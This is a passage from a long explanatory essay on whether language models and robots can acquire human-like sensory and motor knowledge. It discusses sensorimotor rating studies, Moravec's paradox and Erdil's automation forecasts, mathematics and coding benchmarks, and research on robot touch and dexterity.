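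| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the four models met the benchmark in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. The two models trained only on text never met it on a sensory or motor scale.

Xu and colleagues compared each model trained on images with a text-only model from the same company. The improvement was greatest on scales that correlate closely with vision in people's ratings, including touch and how easy something is to imagine. The strength of a scale's link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that between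 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision, but only from 0.38 to 0.58 for actions of the foot and leg.

The results don't establish that images supplied what text lacked, because the models also differed in other ways that their makers have not fully disclosed. Gemini had also learned from images but still missed the benchmark on every sense, including sight.

 

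A poor match is also hard to interpret. A person asked how much she experiences a flower with her torso answers from her own experience, while a model has to predict what people would say. Its predictions may be wrong because it has too little information about flowers and bodies, or about how people use the scale.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that also accepts images. Before further training, its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, which is another reason to doubt that images alone explain GPT-4's improvement. They trained it on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its agreement with people about which words have similar sensory and motor profiles rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

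Training on Dutch ratings also helped with English words, raising agreement to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement about movement rose too, from 0.105 to 0.345. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less, which suggests that part of what the model learned was how to do the rating task.

The model still had no skin or muscles, and the extra training gave it only numbers that people had reported. So it could learn at least some of the missing knowledge from what people had written down. This counts against the stronger version of the data claim, that no recording could ever be enough, but only for this kind of knowledge. Rating how much "lift" involves the arms is much easier than judging how much force to use when lifting a particular woman.

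Making models larger has not by itself closed the gap between them and people. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger OpenAI models came closer to people's sensory ratings, but every model still differed from people more than people differed from one another. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent gap between people and 21 frontier and open models in listing the properties of abstract concepts, a task in which people mention sensations, feelings and social situations. It also reports that Google's Gemma models have internal features related to such experiences, so the models may hold some of this information without using it as people do.

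### Colour, pitch and taste from text

Models do better at judging how similar two sensations are. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), GPT models compared pairs of colours, pitches, levels of loudness, consonants, tastes and timbres. Their similarity judgments correlated significantly with people's in all six areas. When the researchers mapped the judgments, they recovered the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. They regard the results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

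The colour result needs some care, because a model could get some of the similarities right by arithmetic. The researchers identified colours by hex codes, which give the amount of red, green and blue light in a shade. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, pure red is (255, 0, 0), a standard orange is (255, 165, 0) and a standard green is (0, 128, 0). The straight-line distance from red to orange is 165, and from red to green about 285.

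But ordinary words carry similar information. Suppose someone counts how often three colour words appear near four other words in a small collection of text. These counts are invented.

| | fire | sunset | grass | sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| orange | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| green | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

Each row is a list of numbers, and cosine similarity is a standard way to compare two lists. To calculate it, we multiply the lists column by column, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the two words appear near the same other words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no neighboring words in common.

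For red and orange, the sum is 48 + 48 + 1 + 1 = 98. Both lists have a length of √102, so the similarity is 98/102, or about 0.96. For red and green, the sum is 8 + 6 + 9 + 4 = 27, and the similarity is 27/(√102 × √99), or about 0.27. Someone who has never seen a colour could work out from these counts that red is close to orange and far from green.

This works because people write about what they see. Fires and sunsets are both red and orange, so the words "red" and "orange" appear in similar contexts. Language models learn to predict words rather than keep a table like this one, but words that appear in similar contexts call for similar predictions. With billions of sentences, the same process can pick up much finer distinctions. It will miss whatever people rarely mention, which fits Ostarek and colleagues' argument about the colours of animals.

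### Knowing that shades are similar and picking one out

The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts uses the example of a blind man to show that people can understand colour in a purely abstract way. He may know that red is closer to orange than to green, but still be unable to tell whether his shirt matches his trousers because he can't see what colour they are.

The same limit applies to the table of counts. Suppose a camera can measure how alike three unlabelled paint chips are, one red, one orange and one green. Green is the odd one out both in the table and among the chips, so a program could match the word "green" to the right chip. But red and orange are equally similar to green in the table, at about 0.27, so the program can't use the table to work out which of the other two chips is red. Labelling either one would identify both. The program therefore needs a sensor and a little labelled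 data, but less than it would need without the text.

People may need to learn such links too. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who knew a cube and a sphere by touch could tell them apart by sight alone after gaining vision. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who gained sight through treatment. They could tell objects apart by sight but could not match them to objects they knew by touch. According to *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, the philosopher John Schwenkler objects that the children may not yet have been able to see the shapes as shapes. They could have matched objects by sight using simpler features, such as the number of lines. If so, they failed because their vision was still poor, and the experiment does not answer Molyneux's question.

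A machine can easily learn to link colour words to colours, because cameras are common and the internet is full of captioned pictures. Touch is harder. A model could learn from text that "limp" is closer to "slack" than to "rigid", but to recognise a limp arm it would need pressure or force readings from real arms, with some indication of which were limp, and far fewer people have recorded those.

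## Does Moravec's paradox predict what machines will find hard?

Missing recordings are one explanation of why machines do better with words than with limp arms. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed an evolutionary explanation, which sceptics still use to argue that the senses will hold machines back.

### A billion years of practice

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, which could already prove theorems and play checkers. Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Some people who wrote reasoning programs seemed to suspect that the roboticists were less clever than they were.

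Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to give computers an adult's performance on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. The psychologist Steven Pinker later summarized the point as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard" (quoted in The Atlantic's *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, 2023).

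*On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints Moravec's explanation. For about a billion years, the animals that most quickly chose the right action from unclear perceptions have often won the food, space and mates. Large parts of the human brain therefore became very good at seeing and moving, but people overlook these skills because everyone has them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec believed that people had not yet mastered it. He thought it was "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it".

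Moravec's favourite illustration was chess. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon University had built desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that humans in general are bad at chess. On this view, the champion Magnus Carlsen is much better than other people at something no person does well.

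Moravec expected machines to master perception eventually. His phrase "difficult or impossible" described the computers of his day, and he thought their main fault was that they were too slow. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, says he disagreed on this with his adviser John McCarthy, who thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In 1991 Moravec expected hardware to match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence within fifty years. He also published a timetable in which robots would clean bathrooms and cook meals by about 2010, learn from their mistakes by 2020, rehearse tasks in a simulator by 2030 and reason by 2040.

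The bathroom-cleaning robot is behind the schedule Moravec predicted, while reasoning came ahead of it, in programs that have no body. But Moravec's argument doesn't support the view that machines will never do a carer's work, since he gave dates for when they would.

### What the genome cannot hold

In *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) tries to repair the evolutionary explanation. He argues that a skill's age cannot fully explain how hard it is for machines, because basic communication is also old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. His version of the explanation has four steps.

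**The genome is too small to store the brain's connections.** The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Recording the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it holds 2 bits per pair, or 750 megabytes in total. Erdil puts the figure at 400 megabytes, but with either number the connections need more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome can hold.

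**Evolution tuned how the brain learns.** The genome can specify the brain's general layout, its learning method and some basic instincts. Each person acquires the rest through experience. In machine-learning terms, evolution is comparable to designing a network and its training procedure, and childhood to the training run.

**Natural selection tuned old and vital skills the most.** Because selection is slow, a skill had to exist for a long time to become highly tuned, and it had to make a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too new. Communication is old, but it brought little advantage until humans developed culture, because an animal gains little from communicating well when others communicate badly.

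**Skills that evolution has heavily tuned vary little between people, so they look easy.** Erdil says that nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's for genetic reasons, but one person could easily be ten times as productive as another in mathematical research. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers exceed everyone else, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling muscles. Erdil thinks this ranking is exactly backwards.

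The second step is less secure than the first. A short set of rules can generate a large, orderly pattern of neural wiring, and a foal can stand within a couple of hours of birth, before it has had much time to learn. The "basic instincts" may therefore include a good deal of motor skill. That would not weaken Erdil's conclusion much, because evolution also spent a long time developing a foal's inborn balance, and engineers have to supply it some other way.

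Erdil infers from these steps that the larger the gap between the median person and the best people on a task, given equal training, the earlier AI should automate it. After a few months of training, most carers can help a frail woman to her feet and the best is not ten times better than the rest, whereas a few students are far ahead after the same time spent on mathematics. AI should therefore automate mathematics first. Erdil adds that AI should automate a task earlier if it can train on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and he treats the gap as one signal among many.

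Gaps between top and median performers have other causes, though. The most successful stock pickers are far ahead of the median investor partly because of luck, so their lead is weak evidence about what evolution did or whether a machine could pick stocks.

### The tasks nobody talks about

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. He argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has tested it. A test would take a fair sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results.

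He divides all tasks into four groups. Some are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers solve thousands of these, and nobody writes papers about them. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered ancient scripts, and researchers mostly avoid them because they make no progress. Researchers do discuss the other two groups. Football is easy for people and hard for machines, so it is a good test of progress. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for machines, so it makes a good product.

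An invented example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 40 easy for both people and machines, 40 hard for both, 10 easy only for people and 10 easy only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6, so a task that is hard for people is usually hard for machines too. Now suppose researchers discuss all 20 of the mismatched tasks but only 2 from each of the other groups. The correlation among the tasks they discuss is (2 × 2 − 10 × 10) / (12 × 12), or about −0.67, so the tasks that are hard for people now are usually easy for machines, even though the machines' abilities haven't changed.

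*CogToM* (2026) makes a comparison like the plot he asks for, within a narrow field. It tested language models on many kinds of question about what other people know, want or perceive, and compared the models' average accuracy on each kind with how often two human experts agreed on the answer. For most kinds the two figures were close, so questions that were clear to people were mostly easy for models. But in one cluster the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, while the models averaged only 30% to 80% and did worst on questions about perception. *CogToM* attributes this cluster to Moravec's paradox. It could equally well be a set of exceptions to the opposite pattern, in which what is easy for people is also easy for models. Agreement between two experts is, however, a rough measure of how easy a question is.

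Narayanan's objection works best against the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. Erdil's claim is narrower, since he explicitly denies that human and machine difficulty are unrelated and wants to forecast the order in which paid work gets automated. Few employers pay anyone to judge the brightness of pictures or to build a Dyson sphere (a shell around a star, another of Narayanan's examples), so leaving out such tasks does not bias his forecast much.

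*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied Erdil's reasoning to a list that AI researchers had not picked, the more than 19,000 work tasks in a US government database. Three language models rated each task on how much performance varies between people, how much data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs and how far ahead the brain's algorithms are. Management, STEM and science scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. These results show what the theory implies across the economy, but they can't confirm it, because the models rated tasks by the theory's own criteria. Schaal also acknowledges that the examples in the instructions may have influenced the ratings.

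Schaal found that better-paid work was more exposed overall but also relied more on tacit knowledge, which counts against treating tacit knowledge and bodily skill as a single barrier. A senior manager may know a great deal that she can't put into words, even though none of it involves using her hands.

### What happened to computer vision

Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. People used to cite it as a standard example of the paradox, since a toddler can recognise a cat and computers could not. Then, around 2012 and 2013, object recognition improved sharply thanks to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and the use of graphics chips to run them. Narayanan points out that researchers had largely worked out the scientific ideas in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. A reader who concluded from the book that vision would stay hard would have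 been unprepared for the improvement.

Moravec's own view of what was holding back machine vision has held up better than his paradox. He had said that vision needed faster computers, and deep learning did need faster chips. But he misjudged the software. In 1991 he listed neural nets among the "well publicized fads" of the previous decade, along with expert systems and fuzzy logic.

The same history is a problem for Erdil. Vision is one of the oldest and most vital skills, yet by his own account machines matched people at outlining objects in photographs in the 2010s, well before they could do research mathematics. He can answer that the internet supplied an enormous number of photographs, and his theory does allow for data. But that would mean abundant data can outweigh hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so the age of a skill doesn't help a forecaster much unless they also know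 how much data is available for the task.

A more recent example, which does not require vision, is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can easily work out for themselves. AI models found it very hard at first, but their scores soon rose. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, lists a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that lets it reuse more of its earlier work. The higher figure partly reflects the software, but even 62.7% is about twice the score of Opus 5.

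Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Moravec thought of reasoning as a thin new layer on top of much older abilities. If so, Narayanan suggests, abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could acquire without those older abilities. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in closed domains with complete rules, such as chess or stacking blocks, and failed on real problems. Narayanan expects AI to do well where it can get quick and accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn who won each one, whereas nobody can tell a machine which of a million legal arguments were good.

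### How Erdil's forecasts have done

In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would partly or fully automate four kinds of work earlier than others: the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He did not expect the same delay for teachers and pharmacists, who also work in person, because their jobs need little dexterity.

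Mathematics has the clearest record. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the benchmark's research-level problems can take experts weeks to solve.

| Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

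The comparison is less exact because the problem set changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that in June 2026 the group corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed another 7. But faulty problems can't account for most of the rise. Even if all 19 had been impossible as written, a model that solved 3 of the other 31 in July 2025 would have scored only about 10% on those 31.

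Leaked answers are another worry, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, with solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked for this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't, the opposite of what a leak would produce. That check was on an earlier model than Astra.

Astra has also produced new mathematics. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower the figure to 186. But open problems in general are still very hard for it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Most mathematicians would solve none, so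 this result limits the forecast's success but is hardly a failure. It also shows that quick feedback isn't enough for AI to succeed, because a computer could check every proof.

The figures for software are large but less reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude and did the counting itself. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had already disputed an earlier, higher claim by the company's chief executive.

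Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers there still direct and review the work. Other programmers use AI much less. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. So Erdil was right about the direction, but most of the evidence is about who types the code, which is only part of a programmer's job.

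The other two forecasts are harder to score. Image generators were already winning art prizes in 2023, so predicting progress in digital art at the end of 2024 was not very risky. Erdil also expected AI to make senior managers much more productive without replacing them, and no benchmark measures that the way FrontierMath measures mathematics.

Humanoid robots can now outrun the fastest sprinters, but according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), they still struggle to handle ordinary objects and adapt to new tasks.

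### Evolution, money or data?

So far, the order is roughly what Erdil predicted. His explanation is less certain, because mathematics and programming had other advantages over robotics. In 2023 The Atlantic reported that robotics had fewer researchers and less money, and that companies that built robots tended to keep what they learned to themselves. A robot's mistake can also break thousands of dollars' worth of hardware, whereas a failed software experiment only has to be restarted. And people produce text in everyday life, but almost nobody records what their muscles and joints are doing.

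In an interview that Gurevich and Blass quote, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun estimated how much more data a child receives than a large language model. The model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which about 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the visual cortex, or 50 times as much. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world. Bytes are a crude measure, since one moment of vision is very like the next. A camera could also collect as many bytes in the same number of hours, but it would not record touch, such as how hard the child grips a spoon.

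The most informative cases are skills for which evolutionary age and the supply of data or practice predict different outcomes. Object recognition is one, and the prediction based on data was correct. Running may be another. Animals moved on legs long before any of them had hands, so on age alone robots should have learned to handle objects before they learned to run. Erdil could reply that human running is a recent variant, or that a fast robot need not run the way a person does, but both replies make the rule harder to apply in advance.

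If robots struggle with the carer's work mainly because data is scarce, recording force and touch from many thousands of real lifts should help them much as captioned photographs helped computer vision. If they struggle mainly because they lack the learning method that evolution gave the brain, the same recordings should help less, and robots will keep needing far more practice than a new carer until someone finds a better algorithm.

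## How close are machines to human senses and dexterity?

Machines are well ahead in sight and hearing compared with touch, as we would expect if the supply of recordings largely decides which skills they learn first, because people have been taking photographs and recording voices for more than a century. Machines are also quite good at balance, although hardly anyone has recorded it, because a simulator can produce as many falls as a robot needs to learn from.

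### Sight and hearing

By 2017, machines had matched people on standard tests of image and speech recognition. In 2015, a Microsoft network made fewer mistakes than a trained human volunteer at labelling photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Two years later, the company reported that its software got about 5% of the words wrong when transcribing recorded telephone calls, roughly the same error rate as professional transcribers.

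A system that can name everything in a photograph of a bedroom may still be unable to determine whether a walking frame will fit between the bed and the wardrobe. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of spatial reasoning with questions about distances, sizes and routes in videos of indoor rooms. People answered about 79% of the questions correctly and the best model about 45%. Those models are nearly two years old, so the gap may have narrowed a great deal.

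In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rate navigation as the most mature of the robot abilities they studied. Robots already deliver restaurant food in several cities, though the wheeled ones occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Robots succeed at navigation partly because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

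Sight also fails at the moment of contact, because the hand hides what it is holding. A carer with an arm behind a frail woman's back cannot see that hand. Some engineers have dealt with this by adding more cameras. The Decoder reports that the humanoid robot Figure 03 has cameras in its palms for when something blocks the view from its head.

### Smell

A carer may smell a wet nightdress before she touches it. *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Olfactory Perception* (2023), by Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, describes the best-known attempt to give machines a similar ability, a network that predicts a molecule's smell from its structure.

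The network treats each molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and chemical bonds as the lines between them. Each atom starts with a short list of numbers describing it. The network repeatedly updates each atom's list using those of its neighbours, so after a few rounds every list also reflects the surrounding part of the molecule. It then combines the lists into one and uses that to predict which words, such as "floral" or "beefy", people would use to describe the smell. Training on about 5,000 molecules that perfumers and flavour chemists had described led the network to give similar combined lists to molecules with similar smells, even when their structures looked different. On 400 molecules new to the network, its descriptions were closer to the average of a trained panel than the median panellist's were.

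The map covered single molecules, but most everyday smells are mixtures. *From Molecules to Mixtures* (Tom, Ser and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to predict how similar two mixtures smell. Both systems need a list of the molecules present as input. Detecting those molecules in the air is a separate problem for chemical sensors.

### Balance and the position of the limbs

Proprioception is easy to give a robot because sensors can measure the angle and speed of each joint. To stay upright, the robot also needs to know which way is down and how fast it is tipping. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (Niu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid whose leg controller works from these few measurements and the controller's last action.

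In simulation, a "teacher" controller learned first, using information about whether each foot was touching the ground. A "student" controller then learned to copy the teacher's movements without that information, which the real robot would not have. During training, the simulated arms replayed recorded human movements so that the controller learned to handle the forces from the moving arms on the legs. In simulation, the finished controller kept the robot stable as its torso tilted forwards and backwards over a range of more than 130 degrees.

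Figure, the Californian company behind Figure 03, took a similar approach. Its *Introducing Helix 02* reports that a controller trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and in simulation replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. NTV's *İnsansı robot dokuz günde 560 kilometre yürüdü* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company had a robot walk about 560 km on a treadmill in nine days. This mainly tested the hardware, since conditions on a treadmill vary little.

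In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argued that two-legged robots were not yet safe for people to stand near while the robots walked, a problem he treated as separate from the use of hands. This would limit their use in care work, most of which is done close to frail people.

### What a hand feels

Brooks mainly argues that humanoid robots will not become dexterous without a much better sense of touch. He draws on Roland Johansson's decades of research on touch at Umeå University in Sweden. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. These receptors differ in how large a patch of skin they cover and in whether they keep responding while the pressure lasts or respond mainly when it changes.

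Muscles and tendons have receptors of their own. The last column of this table applies what Brooks reports to the carer.

| Receptor | What it detects | What it could tell the carer |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel cell complexes | Gentle indentation | The edge of a seam or a dressing under the nightdress |
| Meissner corpuscles | Faint vibrations as something starts to slip | The woman's hand is sliding out of hers |
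| Pacinian corpuscles | Vibrations, from deeper in the skin | The bed frame has shifted |
| Ruffini endings | Stretching of the skin | The load is pulling sideways |
| Muscle spindles | The length of a muscle and its stretching | Her own arm is giving way |
| Golgi tendon organs | Tension in a muscle | How much weight she has taken |

Biologists have found fifteen families of nerve cells that contribute to touch in the hand, including those for temperature and pain. Even a very fine grid of pressure sensors therefore misses much of what the hand senses.

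Two videos from Johansson's laboratory show what happens without some of this information. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised, though she can still feel the rest of her fingers and the forces in her muscles. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the match the right way round. She eventually lights it, taking about four times as long.

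This is one person doing one task, but it vividly shows how much fingertips normally contribute. It is weaker evidence about robots, because she had relied on feeling in her fingertips all her life and had no time to adapt when she suddenly lost it. Ian Waterman, who lost touch and proprioception below the neck, eventually learned to do by sight much of what he had once done by feel. A robot that has never had touch may learn to use its cameras from the start, though Waterman's recovery suggests that the resulting skill could be slow and fragile.

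### Is touch impossible to record?

Besides the number of receptors, Brooks points to how engineers prepare data for learning. The companies he criticises hope to repeat what happened with speech, images and text, where learning from huge amounts of data beat hand-written rules. He replies that in all three cases engineers first converted the raw signals into a form suitable for the network, using technology that people had developed for communicating with one another.

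To process speech, a program typically measures the sound 16,000 times a second, cuts it into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and separates each slice into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Cameras already recorded scenes in a form that people could view, and the neural networks that transformed image recognition had a structure modelled on cells in the visual system of cats and monkeys. This structure let them recognise an object in the corner of a picture in the same way as one in the middle. People had already turned language into symbols by writing it down. Before a language model learns from text, software splits it into pieces drawn from a set of about 50,000 common ones.

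People have established ways to record and transmit speech and images, but not to record a touch and let someone else feel it. Brooks therefore thinks Figure and Tesla were collecting the wrong data when they trained robots on video of people's hands. He also endorses his colleague Benjie Holson's list of limitations in teaching robots by remote control: operators usually get no sense of force at the robot's wrist, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and feel nothing through its skin. Holson guessed from videos that the resulting precision was about 1 to 3 cm.

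Brooks discloses a commercial interest. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it builds them if humanoid robots are about to take over.

He is right about where the early successes came from, but that doesn't mean every new sense needs a front end designed in advance. Many image models since 2020 have dropped the structure he describes. They cut a picture into patches and learn from data much of what the older design had built in. For touch, a robot needs only numbers from its own sensors, which a computer can store, rather than a recording that a person could feel again.

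Replaying touch matters more when a person teaches the robot, because an operator who can't feel how hard the robot is gripping can't demonstrate a careful grip. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that partly solves this problem. The wearer puts her hand in a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm away. When she moves her fingers, the robot's fingers move too, and their touch sensors record each contact. She feels some of the force at her joints.

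### Training a robot to expect touch

Niu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Texas at Arlington and the Bosch Center for AI built a humanoid and used it to test how useful recorded touch data is. Each of its hands gives 1,062 touch readings from 17 areas of the fingers and palm. By Brooks's figure, that is about one reading for every 16 receptors in a human hand.

An operator in a virtual-reality headset demonstrated five tasks, for about an hour each, except that the tea task had 40 minutes:

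- fit a T-shaped block into a base with 3.5 mm of clearance
- push a book until it overhangs the edge of a table, then grasp and shelve it
- fold a towel
- squat, pick up a scoop and transfer cat litter to a bin
- carry two cups of tea to another table

The usual method would train the controller only to copy the operator's actions. Niu and colleagues also made it predict what its hands were about to feel, which they call touch dreaming. Training reduced a combined error:

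total error = action error + λ_F × force error + λ_Z × touch error

The force error measures how badly the controller predicted the forces in the finger joints over the next few moments, and the touch error does the same for contact with the skin. The two λs set how much each error counts toward the total. To keep the total low, the controller has to learn both what the operator did next and how its own movements lead to contact.

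Most of the 1,062 touch readings are blank or noisy at any given moment, so a second network condenses them into a short summary, and the controller predicts that summary. If both networks learned freely together, they could settle on a summary that hardly changed, which would be easy to predict but useless. Niu and colleagues prevented this by making the second network a slowly updated average of the part of the controller that reads touch. They switch the predictions off when the robot works, but the robot still reads its touch sensors.

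They ran 20 trials per task and compared the new controller with ACT, an established method of learning from demonstrations, both with and without touch. Compared with the better version of ACT on each task, the new controller raised the average success rate by 30.0 percentage points, a relative gain of 90.9%, which implies an increase from about 33% to about 63%.

Touch can't explain all of the improvement, because the new controller also has a different design. In the tea task, ACT often grasped both cups correctly and then failed to turn and walk properly. A more informative comparison changed one part of the new controller at a time, on two of the tasks. Adding touch readings without having the controller predict anything helped on the towel task but not the block task, and slightly lowered the average. Predicting the condensed summary of the touch readings gave a success rate 30% higher,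 in relative terms, than predicting the raw readings.

This gives Brooks some support, since it suggests that adding touch sensors is not enough and that the form of the data matters. But the network learned that form by itself, from about an hour of practice per task, without anyone first having to work out how to represent touch.

Another result fits his argument less well. *PredTac* (2026) describes a system that trains with touch sensors and learns to predict their current readings from its other inputs. The robot then uses these predictions instead of the sensors. On three real tasks, it did better than a version of ACT that relied on vision and came close to one that used measured touch. So a robot may need touch sensors only while it is learning a task. The system's developers acknowledge that they have not yet shown how well it works in new conditions, and predictions based on familiar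 objects could be badly wrong for an unfamiliar one.

Some commercial humanoids also have hands with touch sensors. The fingertips of Figure's robot, Figure 03, can detect a force equal to the weight of about three grams, slightly more than a US penny. The Decoder reports demonstrations in which the robot unscrewed a bottle cap, took a single pill from a medicine box and dispensed 5 ml from a syringe. Figure calls these results early.

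### What robots can do, task by task

Rivière and Denain judge robots by the work they can do rather than by their sensors. For each task, they looked for evidence of reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new places and objects, then gave the task one of five ratings, from "early research stage" to "production deployment". The table shows the ratings as of February 2026 for the eleven tasks that involve handling things.

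| Task | Rating | Best evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick warehouse items of varied weight and fragility | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed | It works in an area closed to people |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% accuracy over an hour | Roughly four times slower than a worker |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts | 75% on harder items such as jeans |
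| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in homes absent from the training data | Often fails at the first try |
| Insert small objects | Significant limits in lab | Keys, earphones and shoelaces | Success with new objects |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Four rigid connectors, 27 seconds each | Nobody had tried the whole job in a cramped case |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loading a dishwasher, wiping surfaces | One robot that does all of it |
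| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carrying a bag out of a building | Removing the bag from its bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Pouring from a watering can | Accuracy, since water went on leaves and floor |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilling meat, making a sandwich | Pasta, salad and learning new recipes |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Positioning one type of plank | A person did all the screwing |

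The warehouse robots handle thousands of kinds of object, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. So variety alone doesn't stop robots. But the company can arrange the warehouse to suit the robot and keep it that way, and each pick is a short, simple action. Homes are harder because they change every day and jobs like cooking require many actions in sequence.

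The ratings are already dated. In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its robots sorting packages for about 200 hours, in eight-hour shifts. NTV reported a total of 249,560 packages, or about one every three seconds. The livestream is much stronger evidence of endurance than the one-hour video available in February, though it still shows only one repeated task.

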